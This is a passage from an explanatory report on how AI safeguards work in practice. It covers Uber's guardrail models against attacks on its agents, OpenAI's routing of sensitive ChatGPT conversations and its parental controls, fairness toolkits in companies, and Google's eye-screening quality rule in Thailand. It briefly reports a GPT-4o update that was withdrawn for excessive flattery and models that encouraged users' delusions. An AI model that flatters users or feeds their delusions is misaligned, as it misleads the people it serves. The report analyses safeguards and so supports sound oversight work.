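| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |

Uber deployed the model that let through the most attacks in this comparison. The only other model that was fast enough would have blocked a third or more of legitimate requests. Qwen3-VL-30B did nearly as well as Uber's choice with legitimate requests and let through half as many attacks, but it took 55 milliseconds longer.

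The engineers found a similar trade-off when they tested different instructions for the filter. One version lists each agent's purpose, and the filter blocks everything else. On their own benchmark, it wrongly approved 4.7% of the requests and replies it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut the wrong approvals to 2.0% but raised the wrong blocks to 8.2%. If 1 request in 1,000 should be blocked, the longer instructions would correctly block about 27 more requests per million and wrongly block about 46,000 more. Pal and colleagues rated the shorter version best on the benchmark, but the system Uber runs also uses lists of forbidden requests, including one of common attacks that all its agents share.

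To find false alarms before customers did, the engineers also tested each new set of instructions in "shadow mode", where it classifies real requests without blocking any. Engineers compare its decisions with the current version's, and people review the disagreements. The new version then blocks requests in a limited share of traffic before it takes over fully.

The team reports that in production the filter wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%. The second figure is hard to interpret because it could be a share of harmful requests or of all requests. The first may not count the 2.1% of prompts that the system rejects for exceeding its length limit, whatever they contain. If most of those are legitimate and the customer gets no answer, the share of customers wrongly turned away is higher than 1%.

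Uber has its own reasons to keep a filter running. For example, the filter stops a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice, which protects the company as well as the customer. A business would have less reason to accept the delays and lost customers a filter causes if it blocked only rare attacks on other people.

Uber's choices are direct evidence that a business will reject stricter filters because of false alarms and delay. But Uber made them before launch, so they don't show how often businesses loosen or remove a filter already running. The two filter studies described earlier can't show this either, because they are benchmarks.

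### OpenAI's switch to another model

ChatGPT's paying users can choose between models, and in 2025 many were attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its warm style. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August when it launched GPT-5, but after protests brought it back for paying users within days. Seven weeks later, some of these users found that ChatGPT was answering certain messages with a different model from the one they had selected.

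OpenAI had announced the practice beforehand in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), which describes a router, a program that chooses a model based on the content of the conversation. The company planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. Its stated reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

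The plan followed reports that some ChatGPT models had encouraged users' delusions. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* also mentions a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI, brought after a teenage boy who had talked to ChatGPT for months died by suicide.

When users complained in late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI had started testing the router, that it worked message by message, and that any switch was temporary. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that this is much broader than acute distress. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active only if they asked. Users could not turn the switching off, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua.

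### What users objected to

Some users objected to losing a choice, and others to losing it without notice. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "basically UI theater". In Reddit posts collected in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), one user said that ChatGPT ignored the model they had selected and disrupted their work, and another said that new safety updates blocked conversations they had held safely for months.

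Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied the protest on a larger scale, using 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, users opposed routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's behaviour in 21%, and asked for more control over which model they used in 20%. They more often demanded that OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility (46%) and that it restore or keep GPT-4o (42%).

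The reasons in these posts suggest two separate complaints. Of the posts that opposed routing and similar changes, 39% described the alternatives as not equivalent and 30% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers. Only 15% appealed to users' rights, compared with half of the posts that asked for more control. A better replacement model might therefore have satisfied many people who objected to routing, but it would not have satisfied those who objected to being overruled.

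The percentages describe committed protesters, who wrote about ten posts each on average, and do not represent ChatGPT users in general. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. An early check on 200 posts found fair agreement about users' reasons, but the sorting of their demands had not yet been checked in a similar way. The category that includes routing also covers other changes, so readers can't tell from it how many people objected to routing alone.

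An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), helps explain why the override caused such anger. Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the August protest, before the switching began. About 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief or friendship showed no such pattern.

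This fits the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people resist a restriction more strongly when somebody openly imposes it. But part of the association comes from how Lai measured it. Lai used word lists for both measures, and the "rights" list included words about choice and consent, which people who write that OpenAI took away their choice are likely to use anyway.

Neither study shows whether the switching drove people away. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, but people who had moved to another chatbot had less reason to keep posting. Those who stayed could not disable the router, but they could avoid topics that seemed to trigger it. If people in distress avoided those topics, the safeguard would have made them harder to help.

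### Safety and consent

There is some evidence that newer models handle a crisis better than GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scored 2,100 responses. It found that the newer models were significantly better at recognising when somebody was in danger, and did not find that they had lost empathy. The study did not test the router or GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had named as an example of a model that would receive sensitive conversations.

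Another comparison partly supports users who found GPT-5 worse to talk to. According to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), GPT-5 usually recognised a user's distress in its first sentence and then moved on to solving the problem, even if the user had asked it not to. When one user said he didn't want a script for a team talk, GPT-5 gave him a three-step list of things to do. GPT-4.1, the older model, held back from problem-solving more often. The researchers chose these conversations because they included users who did not want advice, and note that GPT-5's approach would be better in some other situations, such as an acute crisis.

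The two findings are compatible because a model can be better at detecting danger but worse at responding to what people tell it. Switching models may greatly help someone who is thinking about suicide, but someone who mentions a divorce while asking for help with a letter gains nothing and may get a more irritating answer. A trigger as broad as "emotional topics" will switch many more people like the letter writer, because acute crises are comparatively rare. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Turley's statement includes figures on how often the router switched people who were in no danger.

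The argument for overriding a user's choice of model is strongest in a crisis. People in distress may prefer the model that agrees with them most, and OpenAI had already withdrawn one GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering. An opt-out would probably appeal most to the people the switching was supposed to protect. Giving a user one unsatisfactory answer after a mistaken switch is also much less harmful than missing a crisis that could end in death.

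This does not justify switching models without telling users. OpenAI could have displayed a notice each time, which would have addressed the complaint about secrecy and kept the protection. A notice has the drawback of telling a distressed person that the software has flagged them. But users found out about the switching anyway, and some then suspected OpenAI of secretly giving paying customers an inferior product. The override is also harder to defend outside a crisis, because an adult who wants to talk about grief with a particular model is making an ordinary choice about a product they pay for.

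### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept the override but improved the replacement model. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI set that standard and measured the result itself. The figure covers the model's responses, not the decision to switch models.

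OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), from the same month, describes a change to the switching. When a user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model that doesn't reason before answering, such as GPT-4o, ChatGPT would now send sensitive parts of the conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which shortened the wait. OpenAI said it made the change on the advice of mental health experts and did not present it as a concession to the protest.

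Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded more directly to users' attachment to GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that on 14 October he promised a new version of ChatGPT that could have a personality more like GPT-4o's and would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to. Users could then choose their chatbot's style while OpenAI kept control of the safety measures. This could satisfy protesters who missed GPT-4o's manner, but not those who wanted the final say over which model answered them.

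OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Posting under #keep4o was highest around that date, exceeding its August 2025 peak.

### What parental controls ask of families

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, within days of the protest over switching. They let parents set limits for their teenager that the company would not impose on adults, but they take effect only after a family sets them up.

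Under OpenAI's plan from early September, a parent links their account to the teenager's through an email invitation, and the teenager must be at least 13. Once the accounts are linked, age-appropriate rules for ChatGPT's answers apply by default, and the system notifies the parent if it detects that the teenager is in acute distress. The parent can also turn off features such as memory and chat history.

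The default settings help only after the accounts are linked, so the invitation is the step most likely to limit adoption. The parent has to know that the teenager uses ChatGPT and that the controls exist, and then persuade the teenager to join. Coverage can fall quickly because some families drop out at each step. In an invented example, if 30% of parents send an invitation, 70% of their teenagers accept it, and 80% of those keep using the linked account instead of opening another one, the controls would reach about 17% of teenagers.

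Parental controls may reach the teenagers who need them least. Parents who send an invitation probably already take an interest in what their children do online, and teenagers who accept one probably get on fairly well with their parents. A teenager who is hiding a crisis from their family has a strong reason to refuse. Uptake data would therefore need to show which families use the controls as well as how many. OpenAI's plan predates the launch and gives no such data, and the "mixed reactions" that BusinessGhana reports don't measure uptake.

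A false distress notification may start an argument at home, and a teenager who knows that a parent could be notified may stop telling ChatGPT anything important. OpenAI said experts would help design the notifications to support trust between parents and teenagers.

OpenAI was also working on a way for ChatGPT to estimate a user's age, so that it could apply protections for teenagers without waiting for a parent to set them up. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. Age prediction would reach many families who never open the settings, but it would also mistake some adults for teenagers and restrict what they can do.

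### Vetted access for professionals

Filters have a similar difficulty with professionals, because a security researcher and a criminal can send the same words. A researcher who asks how a piece of malware works may be refused, and better analysis of the text could not prevent this. Vetted access is meant to solve the problem by having the provider check who the applicant is and why they need the material, then relax the filter for their account.

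In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 cut the number of refused harmless prompts from 27 to 10 but roughly doubled the number of harmful prompts answered. With vetted access, a provider could use the higher threshold for approved accounts and keep the lower one for everybody else, so the extra harmful answers would go only to people it had checked.

Vetting can also fail. It may reject an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them, and a criminal who steals an approved account gets the weaker filter. Applying also takes effort, so a professional who is blocked only occasionally may switch to a less restricted model instead. To judge such a programme, a provider would need to count the legitimate applicants who were rejected or gave up, as well as the misuse by approved accounts.

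## Fairness toolkits, checklists and documentation inside companies

Filters and parental controls act on a product that people are already using. Companies also try to catch problems before release, and this work falls to the engineers, designers and managers who build the product. Answering a permission prompt takes a developer a few seconds, but pre-release measures can take days, often close to a deadline, and most of the people they protect don't work for the company.

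Three kinds of measure are common. A fairness toolkit is software that tests whether a model treats groups of people differently. Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool are well-known examples. A fairness checklist lists questions and tasks for a team to work through during a project. A model card is a document that accompanies a model and describes its training data, test results, intended uses and limitations.

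### One team's release

In a hypothetical example, a team building a model to select job applicants for interview uses the checklist during planning to write down who the system could harm and which laws and policies apply. Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist* also tells teams to consider overlapping groups, such as older women, because checking age and gender separately could hide a harm that falls mainly on people in both groups.

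When the model is ready, an engineer tests it for bias by calculating its results for men and women separately. She needs to know each applicant's sex, which the company may never have collected, and whether each applicant was qualified, which she takes from managers' past ratings.

| Invented test results | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
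| Qualified applicants selected | 280 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 60 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 340 (34%) | 220 (22%) |

Two common metrics give opposite results here. Disparate impact compares the share of each group that the model selects, and the model selects women at about 65% of the rate for men. Equal opportunity compares the share of *qualified* applicants selected from each group, and there is no difference. A toolkit can calculate both quickly, but the engineer has to decide which one matters for this product. Neither metric shows whether the managers underrated women. If they did, the matching 70% figures mean very little.

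She reports the results two weeks before launch. Checking the ratings and retraining the model would take six weeks, and the product manager has already promised customers a date. The team has run the test and completed the checklist, but it launches the model on time without changing it and mentions the gap in the model card.

### A review of 161 studies

Most of what researchers know about how real teams handle such situations comes from asking the teams. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used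 contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

This is good evidence about what practitioners experience, but weak evidence about causes. To find out whether a lack of time prevents bias testing, researchers would have to give some teams more time and see whether they tested more.

The number of studies that report a barrier is also a poor measure of its importance. Participants describe challenges because researchers ask about them, and later researchers ask about the challenges they have read about. All nine reviewers had published studies that qualified for inclusion, so they were partly summarising their own work.

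Some of the review's statistics also call for caution. It puts the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Its standard deviation for the size of interview samples, 25.79, is larger than is possible with its stated range of 12 to 55 participants. The review's broad findings don't depend on these figures, but they mostly describe Western companies. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and most looked at older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI.

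### Four early studies

Three of the four studies described here share at least one author with the review, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 others to see how common the interviewees' experiences were. They asked whether teams regularly discussed fairness or made it part of their workflow. The 2026 review cites the study among those that found teams doing no fairness testing, reacting to outside reports of bias instead of looking for it, and working with little connection to their company's stated principles.

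For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners over several rounds to design a fairness checklist, a type of tool that companies had begun to offer. They reasoned that people may misuse a checklist that ignores their needs. According to the review, practitioners at the time rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work.

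In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about which company structures helped or hindered responsible AI work, and which they would like to see. The review cites this as one of the studies in which practitioners described a fast, profit-driven pace of work that left few resources for fairness. It also cites the study as evidence that some people avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with better support.

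For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Singh and colleagues had practitioners think aloud as they learned about and used the toolkits, and then ran an anonymous survey. According to the review, participants who considered sex a sensitive feature made the mistake of trying to remove bias by deleting or ignoring it. In the hiring example, the model could still infer sex from other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports club. If the engineer deleted the column from the test data too, she could no longer compare the model's results for men and women.

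### Growing use since 2023

The reviewers found that in studies from before 2022, many participants had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, participants have more often reported using toolkits in their ordinary work and adapting them to their products. Some companies now have jobs dedicated to responsible AI and their own procedures for fairness testing. Practitioners also increasingly report writing model cards and similar documents.

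Checklists appear to have become more useful partly because teams changed them. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail people need to use them. According to the review, data scientists and product managers in this study rewrote checklist items and fitted them into their existing tools and routines.

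Much of the apparent growth could come from differences in who took part in the studies. Companies created many of the specialist jobs during this period, so recent studies can recruit people whose main job is testing for fairness. If a researcher interviewed 20 engineers in 2020, and 10 engineers and 10 fairness specialists in 2024, reported use would rise sharply even if the engineers had changed nothing.

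One study avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. That is better evidence of a change in attitudes, but people can take a subject more seriously without acting on it. Adoption has probably grown, since the specialist jobs are a sign of it. But the review counts studies, not teams, so it can't show what share of products are tested for bias before release.

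### Too general for daily decisions

More than 100 of the 161 studies describe measures as too abstract for real projects. For example, an engineer whose company policy requires a fair model still needs to know which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap should stop the launch. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations were still struggling to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

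Toolkits are more specific, but most of them test a finished model's outputs. Practitioners want help earlier, when they choose data, label it and decide what the model should predict. The fault in the hiring model, for example, may lie in the managers' ratings, which were made long before the model existed.

The right test also depends on the product. A lender must follow legal definitions of discrimination and may face limits on collecting the demographic data that a bias test requires. For a song recommender, fairness may concern how often listeners see each artist. A chatbot has no fixed set of answers to compare between groups, and practitioners report that existing toolkits are poor at assessing harms such as emotional manipulation. Only 19 of the studies proposed a new measure for a particular application, field or stage of work.

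### Missing training

More than 120 studies found that practitioners, including some whose job was responsible AI, lacked relevant expertise. Interviewees from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly struggled to distinguish metrics such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Lawyers and designers, by contrast, understood the goals but couldn't turn them into instructions for engineers.

A safety measure can do harm when the people using it don't understand it. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The hiring team could do the same by reporting the equal 70% figures and leaving out the gap in overall selection. An audit that only checked whether the team had run a fairness test would not catch the omission.

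Training should reduce honest mistakes of this kind, but it would do less to prevent engineers from deliberately choosing the wrong metric, because an engineer who understands both metrics also knows which one would let the launch go ahead.

### Time, staff and rewards

Nearly all the studies mention a lack of organisational support, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Responsible AI teams are often short of staff. They usually have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Managers often resist proposals that would cost money or delay a launch.

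Fairness work is hardest for startups, because they may run out of money before a fairness problem hurts them. Legal pressure isn't enough by itself either. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Companies can also reward documentation. Several recent studies found that some employees' performance targets now include good documentation, and that this kept people working on it even though it took a lot of effort. Practitioners also report more support when customers ask for explanations of a model's decisions, or when managers expect a new law. These accounts come mostly from interviews, so they can't rule out that the companies that set such targets were the ones that already cared most about documentation.

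### Friction with people outside the company

Product teams need some knowledge that their own employees don't have. Since 2023, more practitioners have described asking users and outside experts to test their systems, but mostly late in development, when the main features are finished.

In two studies, attempts to have subject experts evaluate a model failed because the budget was too small and the experts weren't free when the team needed them. Privacy rules can prevent developers from showing patient data to the doctors whose advice they want. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on asking people whether they belong to one.

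Data annotators, who label the examples a model learns from, are well placed to notice problems early. In the hiring example, an annotator might see that the ratings penalise career breaks. But annotators often work for an outside vendor under tight deadlines and have few ways to object to their instructions.

Companies increasingly build products from other companies' models and data, which makes responsibility harder to trace. A firm that provides a model may want to test it for bias but find that only its customers have the data it needs. Those customers may know little about how the firm designed the model.

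### Developers who build on existing models

Developers who build software on pre-trained models, which somebody else has trained for general tasks, read other people's model cards as well as writing their own. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied these developers in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, because the other two contained no useful answers. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses.

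Respondents rated eight kinds of risk as important, with average ratings from 4.21 to 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. But few interviewees described looking into these risks before choosing a model. Five of the 16 mentioned reading about the model, and three mentioned examining the data. Another said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

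Survey respondents also rated poor documentation of models and datasets as one of their two biggest difficulties, tied with staff shortages at 4.26 out of 5. But writing clear documentation was among the things they did least often, averaging 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 4. Depending on the kind of risk, between 24% and 34% gave documentation low priority. This fits the incentive problem that Herley described in computer security, because developers who write model cards spend time on work that mostly benefits strangers.

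The gap between awareness and practice is less certain for the early stages of a project. The survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which left out researching a model or dataset beforehand. The finding that developers neglect this step therefore depends on what 16 interviewees happened to mention. Most survey respondents said they regularly carried out the practices it did cover. Those answers may be too favourable, because saying that you follow a practice is easy, as is agreeing that a risk is important.

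Among the 874 incidents, 50.3% involved unreliable performance, 32.4% harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and 30.9% irresponsible or unintended use, with some incidents counted in more than one category. Irresponsible use received the lowest importance rating in the survey, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that developers pay it too little attention. But its rating of 4.21 is still high, and incidents reported to a database don't show how often each kind of failure occurs. The surveyed developers may also have had no involvement with the systems in the database.

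### Better tools or different incentives

This evidence may mean that teams would use measures that suited their work better. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommended reducing friction in engineers' existing workflows to increase adoption. That was advice rather than a finding, but the teams that rewrote their checklists provide some support for it. Facebook's experience with Infer also supports it, since developers largely ignored the tool's bug reports until the same analysis appeared during code review.

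The other reading is that no tool will get much use while companies reward people for shipping products on time. The interviews about organisational pressure support this, as do the cases in which people put in more effort because of performance targets or customer demand. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) combines the two readings and warns that teams may misuse or ignore tools that don't fit their workflows and their organisation's incentives.

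The survey by Gao and colleagues doesn't settle the choice between them, because respondents agreed with nearly everything. Eighty-five percent considered the lack of suitable tests a problem, 83% the lack of staff, and 74% the lack of money and time. These answers don't show which problem, if solved, would make a difference.

The hiring example suggests that fit probably has more influence on whether teams run a test and run it properly, and incentives on whether they act on an unwelcome result. A better toolkit could cut the bias test from a week to an afternoon, and a team might then run it without being told to. But the team would still need six weeks to fix the model. If the launch date can't move, the test can only produce a written record of a problem that the company knew about and did not fix. A team that expects this may prefer not to run the test, however easy it is.

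To test whether the main obstacle is poor fit or incentives, a company with many product teams could randomly give some teams a checklist written for their product and others a general one, then give half of each group protected time to fix what they find. If poor fit is the main obstacle, the specific checklist should lead to more fixes even without the extra time. If incentives are the main obstacle, most of the improvement should appear among teams with protected time, whichever checklist they have.

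### Does a completed form change the product?

Researchers have seldom measured whether fairness toolkits, checklists and documentation achieve their purpose. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites a systematic review which found that evaluations of responsible AI tools often test usability instead. Users could therefore rate a checklist highly even if it never changed a release.

There are some reports of useful effects. In one of the studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said a Google design guide had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. Teams must notice a risk before they can address it, but the hiring team launched even though it had noticed its gap.

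Practitioners in several studies worried that their own work was becoming box-ticking. The reviewers compare this with what happened in American companies after laws banned discrimination at work. Companies set up personnel procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of employees had not changed. Legal scholars call this symbolic compliance. Deng, Balayn and colleagues think something similar may be starting in responsible AI, though interviews can't show how common it is. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues described disclaimers in documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for failures.

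Model cards can also lack information and detail, according to earlier research cited by Gao and colleagues, and interviewees in the 2026 review describe documents that fall out of date as developers revise their models. Counting completed sections would be a poor test of quality, because a section can contain text without helping the reader. For example, a developer could fill the limitations section with "Performance may vary between groups", but an employer might decide not to buy the product after reading "The model selected 34% of men and 22% of women." A specific card can therefore prevent some harm even if the team never fixes the model, as long as a customer reads it and can choose something else.

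A company could check whether its forms had any effect by counting the releases it delayed, changed or cancelled because of them, and by seeing whether the measured gaps shrank. Deng, Balayn and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for this kind of evidence instead of longer reports, by requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they identified. The hiring team would then have to record who decided to launch with a known gap, and why.

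## The image-quality rule in Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

The nurses who tested Google's eye-screening system in Thailand could not overrule its main safeguard, whereas a product team can complete a fairness checklist and launch its model unchanged. If a photograph of a patient's eye was not clear enough, the software rejected it, and the patient had to see a specialist. The rule worked as Google had specified, but it caused so much trouble in the clinics that Google changed what happened after the software rejected a photograph.

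### The disease and the screening task

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, which can cause blindness if nobody finds the damage early. People often notice nothing at first, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of patients with diabetes.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. If the specialists had read every photograph, each would have had 13,500 patients a year, or about 54 every working day.

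*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the AI system arrived. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased but not how badly. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the results came back one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review reports that the whole process took up to ten weeks, which is possible if a photograph waited a long time for its batch to go out.

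Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. The designers' metric therefore measured how well the system read usable photographs, but not how often a busy clinic could produce one. American and European approval rules also focused mainly on accuracy, so regulators did not address this omission.

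### Why the system refused poor photographs

*Replication study* (2018), an independent attempt to reproduce Google's original results, shows examples of ungradable photographs that are out of focus, too dark or too bright. The blurred or dark area in such a picture may hide the only sign of disease. If the system reported a healthy eye, the patient might go home and lose sight before the next screening. If the system refuses to grade the photograph, the patient goes to a specialist, who can examine the eye directly. A wasted journey for a patient with a healthy eye is much less serious than blindness.

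This reasoning holds only if the patient makes the journey. It also assumes the journey is a small burden, which may be true for someone with a car and paid leave but not for many of the patients these clinics served.

### One patient's visit

Suppose a farmer with diabetes arrives at a clinic at six in the morning and queues for screening. The nurse photographs both his eyes and uploads the pictures over a slow connection to the remote servers that run the software. The system finds no disease in the left eye but rejects the right-eye photograph, which has a dark area near the edge.

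The nurse can see most of the retina and thinks it looks healthy. She retakes the photograph while the queue grows, and the system rejects that one too. Under the study's original rules, she has to refer the farmer to an ophthalmologist. He must travel to another clinic on another day, perhaps losing a day's income, and may learn that nothing is wrong.

Under the old arrangement, the nurse would have emailed both pictures to a specialist and sent him home. He would have waited weeks for an answer, but he would have had to travel only if the specialist wanted to examine him, whereas under the faster system he has to make an extra trip.

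### What the field study found

The visit is invented, but Beede and colleagues reported each of its difficulties. The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the system. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time.

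MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, which it attributed to poor lighting and the speed at which nurses had to work. The figure often quoted from the study is 21% of 1,838 images, or about 386 rejections. The press reports support the percentage but give no total, so the percentage is better established than the number of images.

The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of photographs rejected, because one rejected photograph is enough to cause a referral. With one photograph per eye and a 21% rejection rate, the share of patients affected would be 21% if both of a patient's photographs were always accepted or rejected together, and about 38% if rejections were independent.

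Slow internet connections also delayed screening, even for patients whose photographs passed the quality check. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, much slower than promised.

When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients cared less about whether a person or an AI read their photographs than about how the visit would go.

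### How nurses responded

Nurses in Thailand could not make the system grade a photograph it had rejected, whereas clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya can disregard the AI check there. The nurses instead spent time retaking or editing photographs. A second photograph can help if the patient blinked or moved, but probably not if the room is badly lit. Editing could weaken the safeguard, because brightening a dark picture might get it past the check without restoring the hidden detail.

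Some nurses may have avoided the system altogether. The technology site TechRecipe reports that a nurse who was worried about the burden on patients stopped taking part in the test. The account is brief and second-hand, and it does not show how common such refusals were. If nurses left out patients whose eyes were hard to photograph, the recorded rejection rate would fall even if neither the software nor the clinic had improved.

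The nurses' frustration was also about their standing with doctors. Some had hoped to use the system's results to prove their readings to doctors who dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. When the system rejected a photograph that a nurse thought showed a healthy eye, it still referred the patient to a doctor.

The nurses may have been wrong about the rejected photographs, because their ability to assess the disease varied and a photograph can look healthy when the diseased part is not visible. To check the nurses' judgments, the researchers would have needed an eye examination for every patient with a rejected photograph.

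### The errors the rule prevented

Researchers could learn from observation and interviews what problems refusals caused, but not how many wrong readings they prevented. To measure that, they would have to let the system grade the rejected photographs without showing anyone the results, then compare its grades with specialists' examinations of the same eyes. They would also need to record how many referred patients attended their appointments. Nobody can tell whether the image-quality threshold was too strict without both figures.

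Refusing to grade a poor photograph protects only the patients who attend a follow-up appointment. Suppose 200 patients have poor photographs and ten of them have serious disease. If the system graded the photographs anyway, it would catch 70% of the serious cases and wrongly flag 10% of the other patients. Suppose also that 80% of patients attend when told they may have a disease, but only 50% attend when told the photograph was unclear.

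| 200 patients with poor photographs (invented figures) | Patients with serious disease who reach a specialist, out of 10 | Journeys by other patients |
|---|---|---|
| System grades the photographs anyway | 5.6 | 15 |
| System refuses and the nurse refers everyone | 5 | 95 |
| System refuses and a specialist reviews the photographs first | 6.5 | 48 |

In this example, refusing to grade is slightly worse for patients' sight than grading badly, and it causes about six times as many unnecessary journeys. Referring everyone would find more disease than grading the photographs only if more than 56% (0.7 × 0.8) of refused patients attended. At 70% attendance, it would find seven of the ten serious cases, but 133 other patients would also make the journey.

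The third row resembles the change Google made. It assumes that the specialist can read half the rejected photographs and reads those correctly, so only patients with serious disease or an unreadable photograph have to travel.

### The change to the protocol

In response to the field observations, Google changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records, instead of the nurse automatically referring the patient. Beede writes that this helped ensure that referrals were necessary and reduced travel, missed work and anxiety, but she gives no figures for these reductions.

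The amendment kept the safeguard, since the software still did not grade poor photographs. It moved much of the burden of a refusal from the patient to the specialist, who could use information that the system lacked. But patients with rejected photographs again had to wait for a person to review the images, and Thailand was short of specialists' time. If the ministry met its target and a fifth of patients needed this review, each specialist would have about 2,700 of them a year. That is far fewer than 13,500, but it is in addition to the patients in whom the system finds disease.

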